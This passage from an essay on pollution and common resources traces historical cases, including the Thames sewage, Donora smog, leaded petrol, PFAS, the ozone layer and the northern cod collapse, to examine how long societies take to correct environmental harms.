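Bazalgette's sewers emptied untreated sewage into the river a few miles east of the city, where fewer influential people lived. In 1878 a pleasure steamer, the *Princess Alice*, sank near the outlets, killing more than 600 people, and survivors described how foul the water was. The authorities then began to remove the solids and dump them at sea, but London outgrew its treatment works. In 1957 a Natural History Museum survey found almost no fish in a long stretch of the tidal river. Fish returned after engineers rebuilt the main sewage works in the 1960s and 1970s, and in 1974 a salmon turned up at a power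 station in the estuary. Parliament had solved its own problem within about fifteen years, but it took 116 years to solve the one downstream. Heavy rain kept washing sewage out of the Victorian system until a new tunnel, fully connected in 2025, began to intercept most of it.

### Donora and the Cuyahoga

Donora, Pennsylvania, was a town of about 14,000 people where one company owned both a steelworks and a zinc works. Nearby farmers had been claiming compensation for damaged crops since about 1918. In late October 1948, a layer of warm air trapped the plants' fumes in the valley for several days. Twenty people died and nearly 6,000 fell ill. The company called the smog an act of God and later settled the residents' lawsuits without admitting fault.

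The federal Public Health Service published a study of the Donora disaster in 1949. Congress funded research into air pollution from 1955, but it did not pass a law with national air quality standards and deadlines until the Clean Air Act of 1970, twenty-two years after the deaths. Many of the victims depended on the mill for their wages, so they had reason to fear a strict rule as well as the smoke.

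In 1881, the mayor of Cleveland, Ohio, called the Cuyahoga River, which runs through the city, an open sewer. Oil and debris on the river's surface caught fire about a dozen times from 1868 onwards. A fire in 1952 caused more than a million dollars in damage but attracted little notice outside Ohio. The fire of June 1969 burned for about half an hour and did a small fraction of that damage, yet it became a national scandal. *Time* magazine illustrated its story about the 1969 fire with a photograph of the 1952 fire.

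The river was no more flammable in 1969 than before, but Americans had become much less willing to accept its condition. In 1968, the year before the fire, Cleveland voters approved $100 million to clean up the river. An oil spill blackened beaches at Santa Barbara, California, in January 1969, and millions of people joined the first Earth Day demonstrations in April 1970. Congress passed the Clean Water Act over President Nixon's veto in 1972.

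A disaster therefore seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for correcting pollution. London kept its coal fires after deadly fogs in 1873 and 1880. The 1858 stench probably killed few people, but it reached legislators who could act on it. Disasters led to more correction when the victims could vote or had allies who could, when officials could count the dead, and when the polluters had another fuel or another place to send their waste.

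### What the American laws achieved

Combined US emissions of six major air pollutants fell by 78% between 1970 and 2020, even though the economy grew several times over, according to Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) figures in the American Lung Association's *State of the Air 2026* (2026). Not all of the fall can be credited to the law, since some factories would have modernised or moved abroad anyway. The 78% figure also counts every tonne equally, though the pollutants differ greatly in how harmful they are.

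The gains have been uneven, and some are reversing. Using data from 2022 to 2024, the American Lung Association finds that 46% of American children live in areas that fail at least one of its air quality tests. Wildfires have increased the number of days with dangerous levels of particles, after roughly a decade of improvement under the Clean Air Act. Gounder reports in *One city left with clean air* that the neighbourhoods with the most fine-particle pollution in 1981 were still the most polluted in 2016, though their air may have improved a great deal.

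Acid rain was a harder case politically, because power stations in the Midwest emitted much of the sulphur dioxide that damaged lakes and forests in the Northeast. Ecologists measured acid rain in New Hampshire in 1963, but Congress didn't create a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide until 1990. It capped power stations' emissions at about half their 1980 level, and trading began in 1995. The economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins later calculated that power stations' emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, even though they generated 25% more electricity from coal.

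The permits cost much less than the government had expected. Trading helped, but so did railway deregulation, which had made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming. Many power stations could therefore cut their emissions by switching suppliers. Congress wanted to protect lakes and forests, but most of the benefit came from people breathing fewer fine particles.

The market did not last. In 2008 a federal court ruled against a plan to tighten the system through regional trading, partly because trades could leave a downwind state with no relief from pollution. The two-factory example had the same weakness, since a trade moved smoke next to a school. Later rules restricted trading between states, and by 2012 a permit was worth almost nothing. Emissions kept falling because the new rules were stricter than the old cap.

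The record on water is more disputed. Keiser and Shapiro (2019), in *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality*, combined 50 million readings from 240,000 monitoring sites with a map of how American rivers flow into one another. This let them compare water downstream of sewage works that received federal grants with water upstream. Between 1972 and 2001, the share of waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points, and the grants caused some of the improvement. But after more than $1 trillion of public and private spending, more than half of the country's river and stream miles still violate pollution standards.

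Keiser and Shapiro estimate that making one mile of river fishable for one year through these grants cost about $1.5 million. The grants raised house values by less than they cost, which raises the possibility that a government can overpay to correct an externality. This doesn't prove that the grants were a waste, because house prices leave out some benefits, such as the enjoyment of visitors who live far away and any health benefits that buyers don't know about.

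The economists V. Kerry Smith and Carlos Valcarcel Wolloh found that average water quality in American lakes was about the same in 2011 as in 1975, according to Future of Capitalism's *Did the Clean Water Act Work* (2012). Rivers could still have become cleaner, because the Clean Water Act mainly restricted what came out of pipes, and much of the pollution in lakes is fertiliser and manure that rain washes off farmland. Population growth might also have made the lakes worse without the act.

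### Air and water rules in India

India shows how little a law can do by itself. It passed a national Water Act in 1974 and an Air Act in 1981. *Environmental Regulations, Air and Water Pollution, and Infant Mortality in India* (Greenstone and Hanna, 2014) compared cities before and after they came under particular rules, using cities without those rules as a control. The data ran from 1986 to 2007 and covered about 140 cities for air and 424 for water.

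The most successful rule required new petrol cars to have catalytic converters. It began in four large cities in 1995 and spread to 45 more in 1998. Five years after a city adopted it, pollution was lower than the earlier trend would have predicted. The difference was 19% of the 1987–90 average for particulates and 69% for sulphur dioxide. Pollution had been rising quickly in these cities, so the air did not improve by that much compared with the past.

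The result for particulates is more convincing. A statistical test that did not use the policy date placed the turning point two years after the rule began, which fits a rule that affects only new cars. For sulphur dioxide, the turning point came a year before the rule. As Greenstone and Hanna note, sulphur dioxide comes mostly from power generation, so something else in those cities may explain part of the fall. Infant deaths declined slightly, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

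The water policy, the National River Conservation Plan, covered 164 cities on 35 rivers and consisted mainly of sewage works. It produced no detectable improvement in any of the three measures of water quality. Bacteria from human waste, which sewage works should reduce most directly, showed no significant change.

Greenstone and Hanna cautiously attribute the difference to stronger public demand for clean air. Middle-class families could boil their water or buy it bottled, but they had no similar way to avoid polluted air. The *Times of India* mentioned air pollution about three times as often as water pollution. Citizens sued, and the Supreme Court, probably the country's most effective public institution, ordered the air rules and followed up on them. The river plan went to agencies with poor records, unclear responsibilities and no reliable funding. Some evidence suggests that catalytic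 converters also worked better in cities with higher literacy and more newspaper coverage of air pollution.

The explanation fits the Thames, where Parliament acted once its members couldn't escape the smell. But India's air and water rules also differed in how hard they were to carry out. An official can refuse to register a car that has no catalytic converter, whereas a sewage works needs staff and electricity every day for decades. Even if the middle class had drunk from India's rivers, public pressure might have improved them less than it improved the air.

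### Pollution that nobody has corrected

All the histories in the table are famous partly because they ended well. Writers are more likely to describe a river that recovered than one that is still filthy, and a delay that hasn't ended can't be included in an average. Case histories therefore make pollution look more reliably corrected than it is. They may also make the usual delay look longer than it is, because textbooks rarely mention a nuisance that a town council fixed within a year.

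Worldwide figures avoid this problem, since they include places that have never had a successful clean-up. They focus on PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, which are small enough to enter the bloodstream. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air* (2025) attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution, about one in eight of all deaths. Of these, it attributes 4.9 million to outdoor PM2.5, 2.8 million to smoke inside homes and 470,000 to ozone. The parts add up to slightly more than the total, presumably because some deaths have more than one cause. India and China each had more than 2 million deaths from air pollution.

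Researchers calculate these deaths from exposure and disease statistics, and the results vary with the method. The World Health Organization (WHO) put the toll at 6.6 million for 2021, according to UNB's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026). A United Nations assessment, summarised in allAfrica's *Climate, Clean-Air Action Could Return $15 for Every $1 Invested*, attributes 6.4 million deaths in 2025 to outdoor pollution that people cause and another 2 million to household smoke. Euronews' *Countries failing air quality targets could save 9 million lives* (2026) reports that countries could save 9 million lives a year by meeting air quality targets. We can't combine these figures into a trend. The Health Effects Institute warns that even the differences between its own annual reports come from better methods.

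Measurements of the air are a better guide to whether things are improving. WHO estimates from June 2026 show that PM2.5 declined worldwide until 2020 and has barely changed since (University of Manchester, 2026). Asia has the dirtiest air and has made the most progress, while Africa and western Asia have seen little change in a decade. Over a third of the world's people breathe air with more than 35 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre, seven times the WHO guideline. AQLI's *2025 Annual Update* (2025) estimates that the average person would live 1.9 years longer if the whole world permanently met the guideline.

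*Less Than 1% Of International Development Finance Targets Air Pollution* (Anderson, 2026) reports that international development lenders committed $4.7 billion in 2024 to projects aimed specifically at air pollution, less than 1% of their total. Yet the United Nations assessment estimates that a combined programme for clean air and the climate would return about $15 for every dollar spent, or $4 excluding benefits that have no market price. Elliott Harris, who co-chaired the assessment, told allAfrica that investors hold back because the returns are divided among health systems, employers and people spared climate damage, "rather than landing on a single balance sheet".

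## Harms that were slow, spread out or hard to measure

Some harms are harder to notice than smoke or sewage. Each victim may lose too little to be worth complaining about. The damage may appear so many years later that nobody can tell what caused it, or there may be no instrument that detects it. These features make taxes, lawsuits and bargains harder to use. The problem is worse when the firms that profit also hold the data, because they can decide what everyone else learns.

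### Small losses and large gains

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a much larger group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose ten firms each earn $1 million a year from a chemical that costs each of 50 million people $2 a year. The harm is $100 million a year, ten times the firms' combined profit. If a campaign to influence the law costs $500,000, any one firm could pay for all of it and still come out ahead. No member of the public would sensibly spend more than $2, and each would rather someone else paid.

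Olson added that small groups are easier to organise and that their members notice when somebody doesn't contribute. He thought large groups usually have to compel people to join or offer members something that others can't get.

Olson's theory is too pessimistic about public protest. Crowds came to the first Earth Day even though any one person could have stayed home without changing the result. People protest partly because they enjoy it or think it is right. The theory seems strongest when applied to work like measuring lead in children, which takes years of skilled labor that somebody has to fund, whereas a demonstration takes an afternoon.

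### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault that wastes fuel and can damage the engine. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The next year, workers who handled the compound at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, fell ill. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, 80% of those affected had convulsions and five died.

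Concentrated tetraethyl lead was obviously dangerous, but people disagreed about the small amounts of lead in exhaust fumes. In April 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens to the situation", according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*.

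The US Public Health Service held a hearing on leaded gasoline on 20 May 1925, and the manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of experts investigated. With about seven months to work, the committee examined 252 drivers, garage workers and others in Ohio. It reported in January 1926 that it had no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause disease that such a short study would miss. It urged the government to keep investigating. Sales resumed, but the government did not continue the investigation.

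Industry paid for most of the research that followed. The leading authority for the next four decades was Robert Kehoe, medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. His laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. Kehoe held that lead occurred naturally in the human body and did no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes how the industry also blamed workers' poisoning on their careless habits and insisted that lead in the air added almost nothing to what people absorbed. By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year.

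The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had been trying to work out the age of the Earth. He needed to measure tiny traces of lead in meteorites, but lead from the air and dust kept getting into his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory at the California Institute of Technology. He then found much more lead near the surface of the ocean than deep down. He and his colleagues also found that lead in layers of Greenland ice had increased more than 200-fold since about 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940. In 1965 Patterson argued that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had shown that lead in the body was typical, not that it was natural. By then everyone had been exposed, so there was no clean group to compare with. The American Petroleum Institute, which had helped to fund Patterson's research,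 stopped funding it.

Patterson had shown that people carried too much lead, but not that it harmed them. Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, collected milk teeth from schoolchildren in two towns near Boston, because teeth store lead for years while blood mostly reflects recent exposure. In 1979 he and his colleagues compared the 58 children with the most lead in their teeth with the 100 who had the least. After allowing for differences between the families, they found that the high-lead children scored about 4 IQ points lower. Teachers who didn't know the lead levels also rated these children as more easily distracted. Two psychologists who had testified for the lead industry later accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. Investigators cleared him but found errors in his work. A 2005 analysis that pooled seven studies and 1,333 children supported his result, finding that IQ fell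 as blood lead rose, even at low levels.

The EPA issued its first health-based limits on lead in petrol in 1973, before Needleman's study. Carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in 1975 to meet limits on smog. Lead ruins the catalyst, so new cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of lead's effects on children's brains. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now wanted unleaded petrol on sale. Average blood lead among Americans fell from about 13 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to about 3 around 1990, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

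Poorer countries took longer to stop using leaded petrol. East Coast Radio's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* reports that the United States, China and India had stopped by 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign to help the remaining countries do the same. North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan had stopped by 2016. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021, ninety-six years after Henderson's speech.

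UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion each year. These figures are best treated as rough. The dollar figure comes from a 2010 study that, according to Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, counts lower crime among the benefits. Later reviews have found a weaker link between lead and crime than early studies did.

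Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered Americans' IQ scores by a total of 824 million points, an average of nearly three per person and about six for those born in the late 1960s. No parent could notice a three-point loss in one child. But if IQ scores follow the usual bell curve, lowering everyone's score by three points raises the number of people below 70, a common cutoff for intellectual disability, by nearly 60%.

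### Chlordecone

Caribbean banana growers stopped spraying chlordecone in 1993, but health officials did not find it in the islands' drinking water until 1999. Boursorama's *Scandale du chlordécone* (2026) reports that more than 90% of adults in Guadeloupe and Martinique now have the chemical in their bodies. In 2021 the French health and food safety agency concluded that chlordecone probably causes prostate cancer. According to CORE Econ, by 2012 Martinique had the highest rate of prostate cancer in the world. Chlordecone may explain only part of that rate, because men of African descent also have high rates elsewhere and more screening finds more cases.

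The delay has made it hard to hold anyone responsible. Islanders filed the first criminal complaints in 2006. In January 2023 judges closed the investigation without a trial, partly because it was difficult to prove what people had done decades earlier. The victims appealed.

In June 2026 Parliament passed a law in which the French state accepts a "share of responsibility" for the harm from chlordecone. The original bill had said "its responsibility", but the Senate weakened the wording. The law makes compensation for all victims only an objective. According to Boursorama's *Chlordécone*, the government has a year to report on whether to open an existing fund for pesticide victims to everyone made ill by chlordecone. Jennifer D.'s *Chlordécone* (2026) reports that the fund had received 248 claims related to chlordecone by August, although hundreds of thousands of people carry the chemical.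 Élie Califer, the deputy from Guadeloupe who proposed the law, told colleagues that the state would have accepted responsibility long ago if the poisoning had happened in Brittany or the Paris region.

### PFAS

PFAS, or per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, are a family of thousands of chemicals that repel water and grease. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam. They hardly break down, so they are often called "forever chemicals".

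Much of the early evidence stayed inside the companies. In 1975 two university scientists told 3M that they had found what looked like its type of chemical in blood bank samples. 3M's chemists matched the samples to PFOS, which the company made, but 3M did not tell the EPA until 1998 that PFOS was in the general public's blood. DuPont found a related chemical, PFOA, in tap water near its West Virginia factory in 1984 and did not tell the people drinking it. Internal documents became public after a farmer whose cattle were dying sued in 1999. A later settlement paid for a study of about 69,000 people that might not have happened without his lawsuit. In 2012 a panel of scientists linked PFOA to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

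3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS, and an international treaty has restricted it since 2009. But most Americans still have PFAS in their blood. ConsumerAffairs' *New EPA rule targets PFAS chemicals in drinking water* cites a 2023 government estimate that the chemicals affect up to 45% of the country's tap water.

In April 2024 the EPA set its first national limits on PFAS in drinking water, at 4 parts per trillion for PFOA and PFOS. It also limited three other PFAS to 10 parts per trillion and restricted certain mixtures. In May 2026 it proposed letting water suppliers apply for two more years, until 2031, to meet the PFOA and PFOS limits, and dropping the other limits. Jones (2026), in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, writes that neither proposal was final by 21 November 2026, so the 2024 rule still applied. According to the Environmental and Energy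 Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, the EPA had asked a federal court to strike down the limits it no longer supported, but the court refused in January to do so without a full hearing. The European Union's limit, which took effect in January 2026, is 100 parts per trillion for the sum of twenty PFAS.

Regulators still depend on companies for much of the data. A 2023 rule requires firms that have made or imported PFAS since 2011 to report the amounts, uses and known health effects. The EPA has postponed the deadline several times, most recently to January 2027 at the latest. *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?* (National Law Review, 2026) expects another delay and a much narrower rule. Two former officials told PBS News that the Trump administration had also stalled a study of which industries release PFAS in their wastewater (*Trump administration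 stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater*, 2026).

### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators in the 1930s, and later in spray cans. CFCs were popular because they were neither toxic nor flammable. In the early 1970s the scientist James Lovelock used an extremely sensitive instrument he had invented to detect CFCs in the air over the Atlantic. He wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

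In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) damage the ozone layer. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom is not used up when it destroys an ozone molecule, so a little chlorine destroys a lot of ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists in Antarctica reported that the ozone overhead was thinning dramatically each spring. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) gives the lowest reading as 194 Dobson units in 1979 and 124 in 1985. Scientists call anything below 220 a hole.

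Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, thirteen years after scientists proposed that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. It originally required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but in 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely. Every country has since joined.

The ozone layer is healing slowly. Ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have been declining since about 2000. In the last full assessment, from 2022, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). Researchers now expect the Antarctic to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). One reason for a delay is that ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw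 materials in factories are leaking, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The hole was among the smallest in decades in 2025 and the seventh largest on record in 2026, mostly because of differences in the weather. The NASA scientist Paul Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their peak.

Damage to the ozone layer is slow, invisible and spread across the whole world, so Olson's theory would predict a long delay before governments acted. Action was easier in this case partly because a small number of companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies could develop substitutes and expected to sell them, and DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986. Scientists had also clearly measured the hole over Antarctica, but they had not yet confirmed its cause when governments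 signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, so the hole probably had more influence on the 1990 agreement to phase out CFCs.

The United States, the largest emitter, also stood to gain a great deal from acting alone. The economist Scott Barrett cites a 1988 EPA analysis of what would happen if only the United States met the treaty's terms. It estimated the long-run benefits to the country at about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, and the cost at $21 billion. Acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the benefits were a tenth as large. By contrast, each of Gordon's fishermen lost by holding back unless the others did too.

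### Comparing the four cases

| Chemical | In use from | Public warning | Major limit | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol | 1923 | 1925 | 1973 (United States) | 48 |
| Chlordecone on the islands | 1972 | 1976 | 1990 (France) | 14 |
| PFAS | 1940s | 1976 | 2024 (US tap water) | 48 |
| CFCs | 1930s | 1974 | 1987 (treaty) | 13 |

France banned chlordecone almost as quickly as the world agreed to limit CFCs, but by then the soil held enough of it to stay contaminated for centuries. The length of the delay is therefore a poor guide to the damage, and regulators have much less time to correct a mistake when a chemical is persistent.

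Having few producers doesn't seem to be enough either. Only a handful of companies made the lead additive, and refiners could have raised the quality of petrol in other ways at some extra cost. The small number of producers made it easier for them to defend the additive, as Olson would expect. DuPont could profit from replacing CFCs, whereas Ethyl had little to sell in place of lead. Independent scientists also did much of the important work on ozone, while the lead industry controlled most of the research on lead until Patterson's work.

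I think these comparisons reasonably support the idea that correction comes sooner when outsiders can measure the harm and the producers have something else to sell. They don't show how much each factor matters, because the cases differ in too many ways. They also leave out false alarms, and officials who hear a warning don't know whether it is one. Henderson was right about lead, but the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, for more than twenty years before concluding that the cancers it caused in rats didn't imply a danger to people.

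### Harms that nobody has found

All four histories also exist only because somebody noticed the harm. Suppose companies introduced 100 harmful chemicals fifty years ago, and each year there is a 2% chance that someone discovers the harm a given chemical does. Discovery would take fifty years on average, and about 36 of the chemicals would still seem safe today. A historian could study only the other 64, whose harm took about 21 years on average to discover. The record would understate both the number of omitted harms and the time it takes to find them.

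Nobody knows how much harm has gone unnoticed. Big harms may be easier to find than small ones, in which case most of what we have missed is minor. But leaded petrol did enormous damage for half a century while the leading expert considered it safe.

Luck was part of what limited the damage to the ozone layer. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He argued that if industry had used bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole could have formed everywhere in the 1970s, probably before chemists understood why.

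Even a harm that scientists know how to detect can escape notice if they stop looking. In 2018, data from monitoring stations showed that emissions of a banned CFC were rising again. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The World Meteorological Organization now warns that the ozone monitoring network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

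## Fisheries: collapse, catch shares and partial recovery

Fish are easier to count than lead in children's teeth because fishermen have to bring them ashore to sell, and merchants and governments have recorded these landings for centuries. The records of individual stocks (populations of one species that breed largely apart from others) are the closest thing we have to a long series of measurements of a heavily used, unpriced good.

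People have traded cod for about a thousand years, but under open access only the landed fish has a price. That price covers fuel, wages and gear. Fishers pay nothing for taking a cod out of the sea and earn nothing by leaving it there to grow and spawn.

Suppose a tonne of young cod sells for 1,000 today and would grow into 1.3 tonnes, worth 1,300, if left in the sea for a year. A sole owner of the fishery would wait, unless the 1,000 could earn more than 30% elsewhere. But if a hundred equal boats share the fishing ground, a skipper who spares the tonne can expect to catch only a hundredth of it next year, worth 13, so he takes it now. Scarcity makes this worse because the higher price draws more boats to hunt for the remaining cod, whereas a higher wheat price leads farmers to plant more.

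### The northern cod

European crews began fishing off Newfoundland around 1500. Schijns, Froese and colleagues estimate in *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (2021) that crews caught 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes of northern cod, the stock off Labrador and the north and east of Newfoundland, each year from then until the 1950s. Holm, Hayes and Nicholls reply in *Comment on "Five centuries of cod catches in eastern Canada"* (2022) that these figures miss much of the early fishery, and that landings around all of Newfoundland reached 600,000 tonnes in the 1780s. Their total includes other stocks, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. On either account, the region supported a large fishery for more than four centuries.

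In the 1950s European factory trawlers arrived that could freeze their catch on board and fish offshore in winter, when the cod gather to spawn. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, of which foreign boats took about 690,000 (Baird, Bishop and Murphy, 1991, *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*). By 1978 the catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes. The international commission in charge at first regulated little except the mesh size of the nets. In 1973 it began to limit the total catch, but it set the early limits so high that the fleets couldn't find enough fish to reach them.

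Canada took control in 1977 by extending its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles, and sharply reduced what foreign fleets could take. Managers aimed to rebuild the spawning stock to between 1.2 and 1.8 million tonnes, and in 1983 they believed they had succeeded. But Canada also subsidised a new fleet of its own, which, according to Schijns and colleagues, "continued overfishing". Even when a country controls a fishery, it may not show the restraint that the theory of the sole owner predicts if the ministers who set its quotas answer to people who need to fish this year.

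### Better boats and fewer fish

Government scientists estimated how many cod there were mainly from the commercial catch rate, which is the amount of fish trawlers caught for a given effort, and a yearly survey by research vessels. Baird and colleagues, who worked on the assessments, report that the surveys always indicated fewer cod than the catch rate did. The scientists usually chose a figure about midway between the two, and had no good reason to give either more weight.

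Between 1978 and 1985 the commercial catch rate more than tripled, partly because the new fleet was getting better at fishing. A fleet that becomes 10% more efficient each year nearly doubles its catch rate in seven years even if the number of fish stays the same. Cod also crowd together, so a trawler with sonar can keep filling its nets from the dense schools that remain. Fishermen in small boats near the shore couldn't follow the fish this way, and in the mid-1980s they complained that the cod were getting scarcer.

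The 1986 survey then found far more cod than earlier ones. This was plausible because unusually cold water might have kept fish away from the 1984 and 1985 surveys. In 1987 scientists estimated the 1986 stock of cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes. In 1990 they revised that estimate down to about 60% of the original figure.

By early 1989 the scientists had found most of the error in their estimate of the northern cod stock. Their usual rule for setting quotas now implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for that year, less than half the previous quota. The government allowed 235,000 tonnes, which the scientists' calculations suggested would keep the stock from shrinking further. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* re-estimated the stock from survey data alone. Catch rates had inflated some of the estimates, but the study found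 no evidence that the scientists' assumption about how catch rates track the number of fish was a significant factor in the collapse. The 1989 quota supports this finding, because it was too high even though the scientists had already corrected their estimate.

The government closed the fishery on 2 July 1992 and put about 30,000 people out of work. It expected the moratorium to last two years.

Overfishing may not have been the only cause. The water was extremely cold in those years, and the capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates the rate of cod deaths from causes other than fishing. At its peak, around 1992 to 1994, that rate would leave only about 8% of adult cod alive after a year without fishing, compared with about two-thirds at the rates of the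 1980s. Unreported catches could account for some of these deaths, and the biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing was to blame, not the cold. The two explanations are compatible, since heavy fishing leaves a stock less able to withstand bad conditions.

### A slow recovery and a lower target

The spawning stock reached its lowest point in 1995. Some inshore fishing continued in most years of the moratorium, and Schijns and colleagues suggest that reopening too early may have held the stock back. The stock grew from 2010 to 2016 and then levelled off. On 26 June 2024 the Government of Canada (2024) announced the end of the moratorium, which had been planned for two years and had lasted thirty-two. The new quota was 18,000 tonnes.

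The stock qualified for reopening mainly because Fisheries and Oceans Canada had lowered the threshold below which a stock is in the "Critical Zone". According to the department's 2024 assessment, the old threshold was about 40% higher than the new one, while estimates of the stock since 1983 had hardly changed. The revision had a scientific basis, since the new model used data going back to 1954. National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery* reports that the department's staff still advised keeping the moratorium, while political advisers in the minister's office said that reopening would be "politically a victory". Saving Seafood (2024) quotes Noel Cadigan, a former government scientist, who was "baffled" by the decision.

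The cod have done better since. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the spawning stock grew from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026, and gives a 70% chance that the stock is now in the Healthy Zone. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* objects that the improved status doesn't reflect a meaningful increase in the amount of cod. That seems too strong if the stock really has grown by 60% in two years. But the estimates are uncertain, and the scientists had to leave out recent tagging data to make their model stable. The department also concedes that the stock's apparent status has improved more than the amount of fish justifies.

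By the department's figures, the Healthy Zone now begins at about 475,000 tonnes of spawning fish, less than half the lowest target that managers adopted after 1977. Some of the reduction may be realistic, because the models have changed and a sea with fewer capelin may support fewer cod. But there is a risk of what fisheries scientists call a shifting baseline, in which each generation treats the depleted sea it inherited as normal.

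| Period | Northern cod catch, tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| 1500s to 1950s | 100,000–200,000 (disputed) |
| 1968 | 810,000 |
| 1978 | about 140,000 |
| 1982–1989 | 230,000–266,000 |
| 2016–2023 | 9,000–13,000 |
| 2025 | 28,000 |

In June 2026 the government raised the quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. With foreign and recreational catches, the total will exceed 65,000 tonnes, according to Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026). The department projects a 44% chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than it is now if catches are about 64,000 tonnes, compared with 21% if there is no fishing.

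Schijns and colleagues calculate that if Canada had held fishing steady in the 1980s, boats could have kept catching about 200,000 tonnes a year, more than three times the new quota. The neighbouring stock off Newfoundland's south coast has not recovered at all. *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026) reports that it was at its lowest level on record in November 2026.

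### How a catch share changes the incentive

A limit on the total catch can protect a stock, but fishermen still compete to catch as much as they can before the fleet reaches the limit. Alaska's halibut season had shrunk to two or three days a year by the early 1990s, and crews had to go out on those days whatever the weather.

A catch share gives each holder a secure fraction of the total catch, which the holder can usually sell. It resembles a tradable emissions permit, except that the number of fish it entitles the holder to catch depends on how well everyone looks after the stock. Suppose each of the hundred boats in the earlier example has a 1% share. If they agree to leave 100 tonnes of young cod in the sea, each gives up one tonne, worth 1,000, and gets back 1.3 tonnes next year, worth 1,300. Each owner gains from a lower quota for the same reason a sole owner would. The market value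 of the share also rises if buyers expect more fish, so even an owner about to retire has a reason to support conservation.

A catch share changes what its owner wants from the quota more than how he behaves at sea. An owner with a 1% share who secretly lands an extra tonne gains 1,000 and loses only 13, his share of the 1,300 it would have been worth next year. Catch shares therefore still need inspectors, and they also need a sensible limit on the total catch. In the 1980s Canada gave its offshore companies fixed shares of the northern cod quota, but the stock still collapsed.

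### Testing catch shares

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared 11,135 commercial fisheries between 1950 and 2003, including 121 that had adopted catch shares. It counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its previous record. By that measure, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003, and those with catch shares had about half the collapse rate of the rest.

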